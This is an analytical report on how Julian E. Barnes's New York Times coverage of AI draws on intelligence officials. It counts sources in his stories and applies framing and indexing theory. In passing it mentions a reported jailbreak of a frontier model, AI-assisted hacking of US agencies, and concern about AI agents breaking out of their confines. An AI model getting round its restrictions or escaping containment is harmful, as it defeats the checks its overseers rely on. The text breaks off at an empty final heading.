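# How Julian E. Barnes's reporting presents AI threats through intelligence officials

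## Barnes's beat and the stories to be judged

Julian E. Barnes is an American journalist who covers the US intelligence agencies for The New York Times. A Maine native and 1993 Harvard graduate, he began at The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, covering night police stories and education, and worked for the Times in New York from 1998 to 2001. He then worked for U.S. News & World Report, the Los Angeles Times and, for eight years, The Wall Street Journal, where he covered the Pentagon and later NATO and terrorism from Brussels. He rejoined the Times in July 2018, in its Washington bureau, to cover the intelligence agencies, according to the announcement in Roush (2018), *WSJ reporter Barnes joining New York Times*. His New York Times author page, *Julian E. Barnes*, gave the same beat in 2023.

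A beat is the set of institutions a reporter regularly covers, and it largely determines whom the reporter talks to. AI falls within Barnes's intelligence beat because the agencies use it, they watch foreign governments use it, and hackers have recently used it against them. A technology reporter covering the same systems would probably start with the companies that build them and the researchers who test them, while an intelligence reporter starts with officials, many of whom cannot give their names. To judge Barnes's AI stories, a reader therefore has to know how reliable unnamed officials are and how relying on officials might affect the way the stories present the danger.

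### Why the sources go unnamed

In newspapers, an anonymous source is someone whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. Speaking on the record means speaking for publication under one's own name. Intelligence officers can seldom do this, because much of what they know is classified and passing it to a reporter can be a crime under the Espionage Act of 1917. Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor who mailed one classified report to a news site, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison. A 2014 directive from the director of national intelligence also requires intelligence agency employees to get permission before discussing intelligence matters with journalists, even when the matter is unclassified.

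Investigators also look for sources through the reporters. In 2021 the Justice Department disclosed that it had secretly obtained the phone records of four Times journalists in a leak inquiry. Attorney General Merrick Garland then barred most such seizures, and his successor Pam Bondi withdrew that protection in 2025.

The Times's published *Guidelines on Integrity* allow anonymous sources only for information that the paper considers newsworthy and reliable and could not print any other way. At least one editor must know who the source is. Under rules that the paper tightened in 2016, one of its top editors must approve a story in advance if the main news in its opening comes entirely from unnamed sources. The same rules require a department head to approve direct quotations from unnamed sources, which the paper wants to keep rare. Reporters must tell readers what they can about how the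 source knows the information and why the source might want it known. Descriptions of sources must be literally true, so a reporter with one source may not write "sources".

Under the guidelines, however, reporters in some fields, including national security, may have standing permission to promise anonymity. Editors mostly check these promises while editing the story, after the reporter has spoken to the source.

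The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a Times story by Dustin Volz, Tyler Pager and Barnes, has the usual form. The reporters explain that their sources asked for anonymity "to discuss a sensitive security matter that had not been made public". They also separate what all the sources said from what only two said, so a careful reader can see that the suspicion of China has fewer sources behind it than the breach itself.

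The reporters attribute their account of the breach to "US officials and other people familiar with the matter" without saying who the other people are. They could include contractors, congressional staff, former officials or people at a security firm. Studies of the press define an official source as a current or former government employee speaking about government matters, whether named or not. Any count of official sources in stories of this kind is therefore a minimum, because some of the unidentified people may meet that definition.

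The rules concern whether a given claim is sound enough to print, but they hardly address whether the sources, taken together, share one perspective. Five truthful, well-placed officials from the same agency could satisfy every condition. Studying the range of perspectives among sources requires ideas from the study of political communication, and two in particular have been used for decades.

### Frames and indexing

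The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in *Framing* (1993). He defined it as selecting some parts of a subject and making them more salient in a text to promote a particular understanding of the problem. In his account, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment or recommend a remedy. A single sentence may do several of these, and a whole article may do only one or two.

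When someone uses an AI program to break into a computer network, a reporter can explain the incident in three ways. The reporter can present the program as a foreign state's weapon, so that the cause is that state's security service and the natural remedy is deterrence or better defence. The reporter can also present it as a product released without adequate safeguards, so that the cause is the developer and the remedy might be testing before release. Or the reporter can blame old software that nobody patched. All three accounts can be true of the same incident, so a reporter can choose among them without getting any facts wrong.

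Entman gave as much weight to what a frame leaves out as to what it includes. Applying this to Barnes's coverage means identifying the problem, cause, judgment and remedy in each story, and then asking which dangers never come up. The study of frontier-model safety, for instance, covers serious harm from the most capable general AI models of the day, including the possibility that people lose control of such a system as well as the possibility that they misuse it. But the significance of an omission depends on the event being reported. A reporter with a thousand words on a break-in at a spy agency has no obligation to discuss losing control of AI, so leaving it out of that story means little. Its absence would mean more if it recurred across several stories of different kinds, as would the absence of something that other reporters on the same event thought worth including.

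In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists tend to fit the range of views in their coverage to the range found in mainstream government debate, a pattern known as indexing. He tested this on The New York Times's coverage from 1983 to 1986 of whether the United States should fund the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Opposition to the funding was prominent in the Times while Congress resisted it. When that resistance collapsed in 1986, opposing voices in the Times dwindled too, although polls showed that most Americans were still against the policy.

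A reporter assigned to the intelligence agencies will quote officials under almost any theory of the press, so finding many officials in a story does not confirm Bennett's indexing hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that the range of views in coverage should widen when officials disagree and narrow when they agree, and that outside critics should be included mainly when somebody in government already shares their view. Coverage of a danger that independent researchers emphasize and officials do not mention would count against indexing.

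The story that The Straits Times reprinted is a small example of the pattern, though one story can hardly test the hypothesis. Volz, Pager and Barnes reported heightened concern among current and former intelligence officials, but also noted that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had said on television that there was no cause for alarm. The disagreement is between people who are or were in government. Outside security researchers also appear, but they supply facts about the hacking tool rather than a competing view of how worried to be.

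### Which stories count

A story belongs to the set if it has Barnes's byline and AI is central to it. It does not have to be about a threat, because selecting only stories about threats would guarantee the finding that Barnes presents AI as a threat.

Many intelligence stories now mention AI, so this report treats it as central only if it appears in the Times's headline or in the opening sentence as part of the main news. Two stories from late 2026 show how the test applies. Both concern break-ins at US agencies and involve Artex, a hacking tool that uses AI agents to automate an attack. The November story, the one reprinted in Singapore, is excluded because it first mentions Artex in the fifth paragraph, after the reporters have said who was breached and what was exposed. The December story is included because its first sentence, quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies*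 (2026), ends with the words "an advanced artificial intelligence hacking tool". It is a close call, and someone using a looser test would reasonably keep both.

Whether to include shared bylines is a harder choice. A story Barnes wrote alone is fairly good evidence of how he works, though editors cut copy and usually write the headline. With a shared byline, readers can't tell who found which source or wrote which paragraph. Using only sole bylines would avoid this problem, but it would also remove the set's only story from 2026, the year AI-assisted hacking reached the agencies he covers. The set therefore includes stories with shared bylines. They are evidence about coverage Barnes put his name to, but a given passage or source may not be his.

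Each byline has to be confirmed, because Barnes is one of several Times reporters who write about the spy agencies. In June 2026 the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, a frontier model made by Anthropic. *N.S.A. Lost Access to Powerful A.I. Model Amid Anthropic Dispute* (2026), an automated news digest from PULSE, takes its title from a Times headline. The subject looks like one Barnes would cover, but PULSE lists no author for the Times story, so this report leaves it out.

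PULSE is also weak evidence for the substance of the story. Its software wrote the summary from headlines alone and linked the loss of access to the model's discovery of flaws in classified systems. The Times headline refers to a dispute with Anthropic, and DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, refers to a White House decision. The search found no other 2026 story on AI companies or government testing of models that was confirmed to carry Barnes's name.

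Two of Barnes's stories about the 2024 election don't qualify because their summaries don't mention AI. Foreign governments were then running influence operations, which are covert efforts to shift opinion in a target population. The Japan Times' *julian e barnes*, a list of reprints, includes a November 2024 story on a video that falsely claimed Haitians had voted illegally in Georgia. US agencies traced the video to Russia, but a fake video doesn't require AI, since people can stage one with actors and a phone. Pulse's *Julian E. Barnes*, an author page on a Kenyan news site unconnected with the digest, has an August 2024 story on the appointment of an official to oversee election security intelligence.

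Three do.

| Date | Title | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 18, 2025 | "C.I.A.'s Chatbot Stands In for World Leaders" | None | A C.I.A. chatbot that imitates foreign leaders |
| August 6, 2025 | "China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare" | None | The Chinese company GoLaxy and its data on influential Americans |
| December 4, 2026 | Opening words: "Hackers tied to China are most likely responsible" | Dustin Volz, Glenn Thrush | Breaches of US agencies with an AI hacking tool |

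The catalogue entry for *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (Barnes, 2025) lists Barnes as sole author. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) names all three reporters of the December story. The table identifies that story by its opening words because outlets that retold it used their own headlines.

The list may well be incomplete. The Times keeps its archive behind a paywall, and the outlets that reprint its work choose what suits their readers. The Kenyan page, for example, has two stories by Barnes, from 2019 and 2024. Searches for his name also return results about the English novelist Julian Barnes. The missing stories are likely to be the less alarming ones, because outlets around the world repeat news of a C.I.A. breach within hours but may never pick up an article about how analysts use software.

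Reprints can also alter attribution, the part of a story that tells readers where a claim comes from and the subject of this report. The Straits Times placed an AI-generated summary above the November story, stating that investigators suspected China might be behind the breach. But Volz, Pager and Barnes had reported that investigators did not know who was responsible, and that two unnamed people said early signs suggested China.

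No earlier study of Barnes's AI coverage turned up, so there is no published count to check a new one against. There are only three stories to judge, so adding one could change any proportion a good deal.

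## Who speaks in the stories

*China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) describes a Chinese company's struggle to develop predictive surveillance technology while U.S. restrictions were in place. The company, Geedge Networks, sells censorship and network monitoring tools. According to OODA Loop's summary, *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show*, Barnes drew on Vanderbilt University's research into leaked corporate documents. The story has AI in its headline, so it belongs in the set of AI stories, which now has four, two of them from 2026.

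The counts below cover only the two of the four stories that other sites reproduce in full, so they include nothing from 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm involving AI, has the August 2025 story about the Chinese company GoLaxy. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, has the January 2025 story about the C.I.A. chatbot.

### A way to count sources

Anyone can do the count with a printed article and a pencil.

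1. Mark every attribution, such as "officials said" or "according to the documents".
2. Sort each one by kind: unnamed official, named official, document, outside expert, or company or other accused party.
3. Count a paragraph once for each kind of source in it. A paragraph that credits both officials and documents gets one mark under each.
4. Beside each mark, write down the claim that depends on it and whether another kind of source supports the same claim.

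Paragraphs are a convenient unit to count because in news stories they are short, often a single sentence. Counting every "said" would give extra weight to people who speak in quotable sentences. The last step takes the longest and is the most useful, because a total shows how often officials speak but not what the reader is trusting them about.

Some people are hard to classify. Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt researcher who appears in the GoLaxy story, ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, from 2019 to 2021. He counts as an outside expert here because he discusses a Chinese company's documents rather than government matters, but he would count as a former official if people were sorted by career.

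### Documents and officials in the GoLaxy story

GoLaxy advertises itself as a firm that analyzes public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government. An employee angry about wages and working conditions appears to have leaked its internal documents, which Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security obtained. The Times reviewed them for Barnes's August 2025 story.

A first count and a recount under the rules above both gave nine paragraphs citing unnamed current or former officials, no named official and four named outsiders. The recount also gave 24 paragraphs that rest on documents, nine that cite outside experts (named in six, unnamed in three) and six that draw on the company's statement, website or advertising. The figure for documents depends a little on judgment, because 20 paragraphs mention the documents outright and four more quote or paraphrase what appears to be the same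 internal material, using words like "the company says".

Nearly all the detail comes from the documents. Barnes learned from them about GoPro, short for Smart Propaganda System, which GoLaxy says can track individuals' arguments and answer them with tailored posts. The company wrote that it collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat and that it had built profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. It also wrote that it had identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong and then spread messages playing down opposition to the 2020 national security law.

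Internal documents of this kind are good evidence of what a company wanted and what it told its customers, but weaker evidence of what its product can do, because a firm selling propaganda tools has a strong incentive to exaggerate. One passage Barnes quotes, about the system having "already produced certain political effects", reads like a sales pitch. He generally words such material carefully, writing that the company "claims" to have the profiles and that the technology "has the promise" of tracking opinion.

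Four of the nine paragraphs citing unnamed officials also attribute their claims to documents or experts. The claims are that China uses AI companies to manipulate opinion, that AI could make up for China's past weakness at information operations, that GoLaxy's work fits China's national security strategy, and that opinions differ on whether its effort in Taiwan succeeded.

The other five depend on unnamed officials alone. The officials said that U.S. spy agencies watched GoLaxy for signs of interference in American politics and had information confirming its partnerships with Chinese intelligence. They also said that China tracks American politicians' positions, that the Communist Party ultimately controls the firm, and that the United States saw no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation on its own territory.

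The most important part of the case against GoLaxy is the confirmation of its ties to Chinese intelligence. The documents describe work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, but a small company might exaggerate its connections. Former officials made the claim more believable by saying that U.S. agencies had their own information, but readers can't tell what it was or whether any of it came from the same leak.

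The article's most reassuring statement, about the United States, came from former officials, so the unnamed officials in the story do not only raise the alarm. But former officials may know little about what happened after they left, and an agency can miss a covert campaign. Near the top, Barnes writes that GoLaxy "has not mounted a campaign in the United States", but further down he reports only that the government saw no evidence of one, which is the safer claim.

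GoLaxy told the Times that it had not built a "bot network", had done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections, and relied mainly on open-source data without specially collecting data on U.S. officials. It also called itself an independent business with no government affiliation. That claim is hard to reconcile with Barnes's report, based on the company's website and the documents, that the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it. After the Times contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from the site. On Hong Kong, however, the article sets the company's denial against the company's documents and offers no official or independent measurement to settle the question.

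Barnes includes many doubts of his own. Most of the documents are undated, and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023. They do not show how effective the campaigns were, how detailed the profiles of American politicians might be, or whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. An attempt to use Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies to build support for them relied on fake Facebook accounts and seems to have achieved little. Barnes ends with James Mulvenon, an outside specialist on Chinese information operations, who wonders whether the Chinese "can actually do the things they say they can".

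### Named officials in the C.I.A. chatbot story

The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) relies mostly on named officials. It describes a tool the agency built over two years that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Five current, former or incoming officials speak under their own names, in 12 paragraphs. They are William Burns, then the director; Nand Mulchandani, the chief technology officer; Juliane Gallina, the head of digital innovation; Dawn Meyerriecks, a former head of science and technology; and John Ratcliffe, Donald Trump's choice to succeed Burns, whose words come from his confirmation hearing. One paragraph cites unnamed officials of the incoming administration. Barnes quotes nobody from outside government and cites no documents.

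On-the-record sourcing lets readers know what job each speaker holds, guess what the speaker might want, and hold the speaker to the statement later, but it doesn't make the selection of speakers balanced. All five speakers here had led, or were about to lead, the C.I.A. or one of its technology efforts, and the agency had a reason to talk. Nover observed in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the C.I.A. wanted the public to know about this program, unlike many of its others. Gallina gave the reason in Barnes's article, saying that sharing more about how the agency buys and uses technology would make companies want to work with it. Much of the story is therefore about contracting rules and an office renovation meant to impress visitors from Silicon Valley.

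The officials do criticize the agency, but always for moving too slowly. Ratcliffe said it had "struggled to keep pace", Burns wanted it to go "faster and further", and Meyerriecks said it had long believed it could do everything itself. Barnes adds that the changes in the agency's culture might not last. Nobody asks whether the chatbot imitates foreign leaders accurately, or what happens when an analyst believes a wrong answer. Nover also pointed out that the agency had not disclosed which technology the chatbot uses, whether contractors helped build it, or how it keeps conversations secure. A former analyst with doubts about the tool could also have raised these questions on the record.

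The C.I.A. has continued to discuss its AI work openly. In April, Defense One (2026) quoted the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, on new tools for officers in the field.

### The totals, and what they hide

The table gives the number of paragraphs in which each kind of source appears, for the two stories.

| Kind of source | GoLaxy story | C.I.A. chatbot story | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed officials | 9 | 1 | 10 |
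| Named officials | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Documents | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Outside experts | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Company or accused party | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All kinds | 48 | 13 | 61 |

Officials, named and unnamed, account for 22 of the 61 marks, or 36%. But they make up 19% of the marks in the GoLaxy story and all of them in the chatbot story, so someone could support very different claims about Barnes's reporting depending on which article they chose.

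The count weakens the idea that his AI stories simply pass on what officials tell him. In the GoLaxy story he used documents far more than officials, and the June 2026 story also grew out of leaked documents. But both sets of documents reached him through Vanderbilt researchers, so two of the four stories depend on what one university chose to study and publish.

The number of attributions is a poor guide to how much each claim matters. The statement that the United States saw no GoLaxy operation on its territory counts only once, but it probably matters more to an American reader than the dozen or so details about data collection. Some of the broadest claims aren't counted at all, because Barnes makes them in his own voice. In the fourth paragraph, he calls AI "the new frontier of espionage and malign influence operations" without attribution. Officials may have told him so, or he may have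 concluded it from his years of reporting. A reader who checks only the attributed claims will miss this sentence, which sets the tone more than any other.

The count also doesn't show how many people are speaking. The Times's rules on describing sources truthfully imply that "former officials" means at least two, but the nine paragraphs in the GoLaxy story could come from two people or from twenty. The number of sources and the number of paragraphs citing them can differ widely, as in The New York Times' *Chinese Spy Agency Rising to Challenge the C.I.A* (2023), which Barnes wrote with Edward Wong, Muyi Xiao and Chris Buckley. That story is outside the set because AI first comes up in the second paragraph. The reporters say they interviewed more than two dozen current and former American officials, most of them anonymously, and reviewed Chinese corporate and government documents, but only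 eight paragraphs attribute a claim to unnamed officials.

That disclosure, made jointly with three colleagues, is the closest thing found to a public account by Barnes of how he handles sources. The reporters also say that a person who knew about a Chinese surveillance purchase talked on condition that the Times not name the contractors. Readers learn roughly how many people the reporters interviewed and one thing they agreed to withhold, but not how they tested what officials told them or what they did when officials disagreed.

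Like the GoLaxy story, the 2023 story relies on documents for some claims and on officials for others. Internal meeting memos show that Chinese spies in Beijing asked for an AI program to build dossiers on foreign diplomats and intelligence officers. The reporters rely on U.S. officials and the person who knew about the purchase for the claim that the spies now have the program. A reader who distrusted every unnamed source in either story would still know what the Chinese side wanted, but would be much less sure what it had achieved.

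Some sources don't fit any of the columns. In November 2026, Barnes, Jonathan Swan and Maggie Haberman wrote *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* for The New York Times. The article also falls outside the set because its opening sentence doesn't mention AI. It attributes its account of a businesswoman's contacts with a Chinese intelligence officer to "sources with knowledge" of U.S. intelligence reports, and its account of how advisers briefed President Trump to "US officials". As in the November breach story, the vaguer label may include people outside government.

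Outsiders couldn't check the intelligence. In NPR's *What's a Honey Trap?* (2026), Frank Langfitt noted that NPR had not independently confirmed the newspaper's earlier reporting on the case, and Isackson (2026), in *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, called the spying narrative "unsubstantiated". The story Barnes co-wrote, published two days after Isackson's column, added dates and mentioned shipping records, but readers still had only the sources' description of the evidence. The GoLaxy documents, by contrast, are in a university archive, and Ohlberg (2026) has since published a separate report on the company, *Outsourcing Influence*.

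### An earlier test: the Nord Stream report

To judge whether the unnamed officials tend to be right, a reader needs a case in which evidence came out later. The best-known one in Barnes's work is not about AI. In September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. On March 7, 2023, Barnes, Adam Entous and Adam Goldman reported in the Times that, according to U.S. officials, new intelligence suggested a pro-Ukrainian group was responsible.

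The officials, all unnamed, thought the saboteurs were most likely Ukrainians, Russians or both. They said they had no evidence that President Volodymyr Zelensky or his top lieutenants were involved, or that any Ukrainian government official had directed the attack. The reporters told readers that the officials would not describe the intelligence, how the United States got it or how strong it was. The reporters added that the officials had reached no firm conclusions and had not ruled out a proxy force with ties to the Ukrainian state.

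The harshest criticism came from the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh, who had claimed a month earlier that U.S. Navy divers planted the explosives and now alleged that the C.I.A. had fed the Times a cover story. Hersh's original account rested mainly on one unnamed source, so it was no easier to check than the Times article. It is harder to dismiss the milder complaint that, without a description of the intelligence, readers could not judge how much to believe.

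Later evidence supported the main claim. German investigators traced the attack to a yacht that had sailed from Rostock, and in August 2025 Italian police arrested a Ukrainian man on a German warrant. German prosecutors said he belonged to the group that placed the explosives and had probably helped coordinate it. Italy handed him over that November. Polish police arrested a second Ukrainian suspect, but a Polish court refused to extradite him. No comparable evidence has emerged for Hersh's version.

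The officials' statement about the Ukrainian government has held up less well. In June 2023 The Washington Post reported that, three months before the explosions, the C.I.A. had learned from a European intelligence service of a Ukrainian military plan to attack the pipelines. That intelligence does not prove who carried out the attack, and the officials who spoke to the Times may not have known about it or may have doubted it. But readers who were told there was no evidence of official direction would have wanted to know about it.

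One case can't show how often unnamed officials are right, but this one suggests treating their "no evidence" statements with more caution than their positive claims. Later discoveries can confirm that a group existed, whereas a statement about what the government has not seen depends on which files the speaker has read. The former officials' assurance that GoLaxy ran no operation in the United States has this limitation.

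## Which AI dangers appear and which are left out

Three more stories belong in the set, bringing it to seven. In June 2025 Barnes wrote about a study of AI spending by China's intelligence agencies. In February and March 2026 he co-wrote two stories about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its Claude models. The March headline names Anthropic without mentioning AI, but the story counts because AI is the company's whole business.

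Most of the stories touch on several dangers, so the table places each story under the danger that its headline and opening present as the main problem. The table also classifies four stories with Barnes's byline that are outside the set because AI is not central to them.

| Main danger | AI stories (7) | Other stories (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign espionage | 2: the June 2025 study, the December 2026 breaches | 3: the 2023 investigation of China's Ministry of State Security, the November 2026 breaches, the Nvidia affair |
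| Foreign influence operations | 1: GoLaxy | 0 |
| Competition with China | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of US government expertise | 0 | 1: the N.S.A. scientist |
| Domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | 3: Geedge Networks, the two Anthropic stories | 0 |
| Frontier-model safety | 0 | 0 |
| No danger from AI | 1: the C.I.A. chatbot | 0 |

Seven of the eleven stories involve Chinese agencies, Chinese companies or hackers with suspected ties to China. Competition with China is the background to most of the stories, which is the only reason it has no story of its own. Sorting the stories by background would produce a very different table.

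The table has no stories under frontier-model safety, but that also depends on how stories are classified. The category includes misuse, so the story about the December 2026 breaches could qualify, depending on which models run the hacking tool. This report classifies it as espionage because the reporters opened with the hackers' probable ties to China. No story in the table presents a model, or the company that released it, as the main problem.

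### Espionage and lost expertise

The most detailed account of AI as a spying tool predates everything in the set. It comes from the December 2023 investigation of the Ministry of State Security, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge CIA*. The ministry's officers requested the dossier program during the pandemic, complaining to contractors that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district were inadequate. The program would combine camera footage with license plates, cellphone data and contacts, and analyze each person's habits. Officers would use the profiles to choose targets and find those people's networks and weaknesses.

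The problem in this frame is a rival spy service made more capable by China's wealth and Xi Jinping's ambitions. The article implies that the United States should step up its spying on Chinese technology, and much of it is about whether the country can. The C.I.A. had doubled its spending on China since President Biden took office. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the Rand Corporation, said the government had not known that China's leading chipmaker could produce an advanced chip until a Canadian firm revealed it. An unnamed U.S. official disputed this, saying the agencies had already judged the company capable of it.

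The reporters offer no evidence of how well the tracking system works. They describe several spies whom China says it caught, but they don't connect any of the arrests to the AI program or ask how often it might mistake an ordinary diplomat for an intelligence officer. American officials had reason to take the system seriously even if it was inaccurate, since an officer who believes it works has to behave differently. But readers told that China has an AI system that tracks American spies could easily assume it works, when the claim is only that China bought it.

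The June 2025 story drew on an outside source, a study by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) of how the People's Liberation Army, China's military, wants to use generative AI in intelligence work. The company's analysts warned that Chinese counterintelligence could produce convincing fakes to mislead Western analysts and make public information less useful to them. They relied partly on what Chinese military media and researchers had argued, which is better evidence of what the military hopes to do than of what it has in service.

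The company also warned that China's intelligence may become less objective if its analysts rely on models built to conform with Communist Party ideology. The question of whether a model's answers can be trusted applies equally to the C.I.A.'s chatbot, but nobody in Barnes's story about that chatbot raised it.

In the N.S.A. story of August 2025, the danger comes from Washington. Lt. Gen. William Hartman, the agency's acting director, asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, not to revoke the security clearance of Vinh Nguyen, one of his top scientists, but she refused. Nguyen was one of 37 current and former national security officials who lost their clearances that week, according to a summary of the Times story by WMAL (2025), a Washington radio station. Gabbard said she had acted at President Trump's direction and that the 37 had abused the public trust, partly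 by politicizing and leaking intelligence.

The Daily Beast, in *Gabbard Ignored Plea From Acting NSA Director to Not 'Purge' Top Mind*, credits the account to officials who spoke to the Times. Both retellings present Nguyen's removal as a loss of talent. Nguyen had also been the N.S.A.'s first chief responsible AI officer, according to a Council on Foreign Relations profile, so a reporter could also have described it as the removal of someone whose job was to see that the agency used AI responsibly.

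### The two Anthropic stories

AI safety does appear in Barnes's two stories about Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in its classified systems for any lawful purpose, under a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused unless the military gave assurances that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate with no human involved.

Satariano, Barnes and Frenkel (2026) wrote *Pentagon Standoff Is a Decisive Moment for How A.I. Will Be Used* on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for a deal. They treat safety as a political question about whether governments or AI companies set the limits. They report that 28 countries pledged at a summit in Britain a little over two years earlier to address AI's risks, but that the subject has since faded as a priority. Trump had revoked Biden's safety policies, the European Union was considering rolling back some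 of its rules, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others had stalled a ban on certain AI weapons at the United Nations.

Loss of control comes up in only one paragraph of the four AI stories, out of seven, that other sites reproduce in full. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, told the reporters that Washington officials see AI as a tool, while its creators see it becoming something like an "entity" that may behave in unexpected and dangerous ways without oversight. The passage is an outsider's account of what other people believe.

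Frenkel, Metz and Barnes based their March article, *How Talks Between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. Fell Apart*, on interviews with a dozen people who knew about the negotiations. By the last afternoon, the two sides disagreed over only a few words. The Pentagon wanted to collect and analyze commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the N.S.A. use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on the commercial data.

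The San Juan Daily Star's reprint has 29 paragraphs. Six deal with surveillance, almost always as a disputed contract term. One mentions autonomous weapons. One is about the technology's reliability and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The reporters don't explain what he thought would go wrong, although The Atlantic did, according to The Decoder. They note that OpenAI, which got the contract, kept the right to add technical guardrails, but they don't ask whether the guardrails would work.

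About seven paragraphs describe how the negotiators felt about the talks or one another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is "fuming" in the first sentence and later calls Amodei a liar with "a God-complex". The reporters conclude that the deal failed because of mounting frustration between men who had different philosophies about AI and disliked one another. The story treats surveillance as a contract matter and barely discusses the model's safety.

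That is a fair way to answer the headline's question. The reporters had a dozen sources who took part in the negotiation and could describe its phone calls and disputed phrases. An engineer who had tested Claude on targeting decisions could have said whether Amodei was right about its reliability, but would not have known why Michael lost patience. The story's omissions probably result more from its choice of sources than from any view of AI.

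### Stories on government testing

No 2026 story on government testing of frontier models has been found with Barnes's confirmed byline. The Times did cover the subject, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted two of its articles without bylines. These reprints can't establish whether Barnes covered the testing, but they show what the Times's national security coverage contained by that summer.

The June article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), is about an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government said it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the restrictions meant to stop people from using one of the models, Fable 5, for hacking and other harm. Whether such restrictions hold is a central question in frontier-model safety. The article reports that the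 Commerce Department's own testing had found no significant concerns, that several officials thought a key document from Amazon was misleading, and that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the research, said it did not describe a jailbreak.

In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). According to the article, the administration had told AI companies that it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review exempted open models, whose code users can customize, and an executive whose company had been briefed on the policy said these could be just as dangerous. The article also mentions loss of control, but only in part of a sentence, which says Trump had shown no recent concern about AI agents "finding ways to break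 out of their confines".

### Official priorities

If Barnes's stories simply followed official priorities, they should resemble the US intelligence agencies' annual assessment of the main threats to the country. The March 2025 edition treats AI largely as something rival states will use. The agencies judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and they expected its military to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate personas. The assessment covers criminals, terrorists and four rival states, so it has no obvious place for a danger that begins with an American company's model.

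Two of the three AI stories from 2025 match this closely. One covered GoLaxy, a Chinese company working on tailored propaganda, and the other, from June, covered Recorded Future's research on the Chinese military's plans for AI. The third, on the C.I.A.'s chatbot, came out two months before the assessment. But Barnes got the GoLaxy story from leaked documents and the June story from Recorded Future, a private company, so officials did not have to suggest either subject. Researchers who study China and officials who worry about it often arrive at the same topics independently.

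Matching topics is also a weak test of indexing, because indexing concerns the range of views in a story. The N.S.A. story fits the hypothesis well. Its criticism of the director of national intelligence reached the paper because one senior official had opposed another. The February story on the Anthropic dispute fits less well. Satariano and his colleagues reported that governments had lost interest in AI safety, but the story still gave space to people who had not. It quoted Toner, as well as an Oxford researcher and the chief lawyer of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The lawyer said people were overlooking the violence that swarms of autonomous weapons could cause. Under a strict version of indexing, the subject would fade from the news along with official interest.

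The exception is limited, because the Pentagon's ultimatum prompted the story. Outside experts had worried about autonomous weapons for years, and they appeared in this story once the defense secretary had made the issue news. Officials may therefore have had more influence on when the subject came up than on what people could say about it.

These comparisons cover only the 2025 assessment. The 2026 stories still need to be compared with the 2026 edition. Neither Anthropic story is likely to match it closely, since an assessment of threats to the United States is an odd place to discuss the Pentagon's use of data on Americans.

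### How much the silence is worth

Seven stories are too few to show that Barnes avoids a subject. If one in five of his AI stories were mainly about frontier-model safety, the chance that seven picked at random would include none would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Even if the share were 35%, the chance would still be about 5%. The zero in the table therefore rules out little except that model safety is his main subject.

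The evidence is weaker than this arithmetic makes it look, because the seven stories are not a random sample but the ones that other outlets reprinted, summarized or catalogued. The two Anthropic stories also cover the same dispute and appeared within days of each other, so they are closer to one observation than to two. Three of the seven are known only through summaries, catalogue entries or the study behind them, any of which could omit a paragraph like Toner's.

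In the four AI stories available in full, Barnes and his co-authors describe AI mainly as a tool that a government uses or wants to use. They say little about whether the tool does what its owners intend. This is true of their coverage of the C.I.A.'s chatbot and of Claude in weapons, but less true of their coverage of GoLaxy, whose abilities Barnes openly doubted.

### Two explanations for the gap

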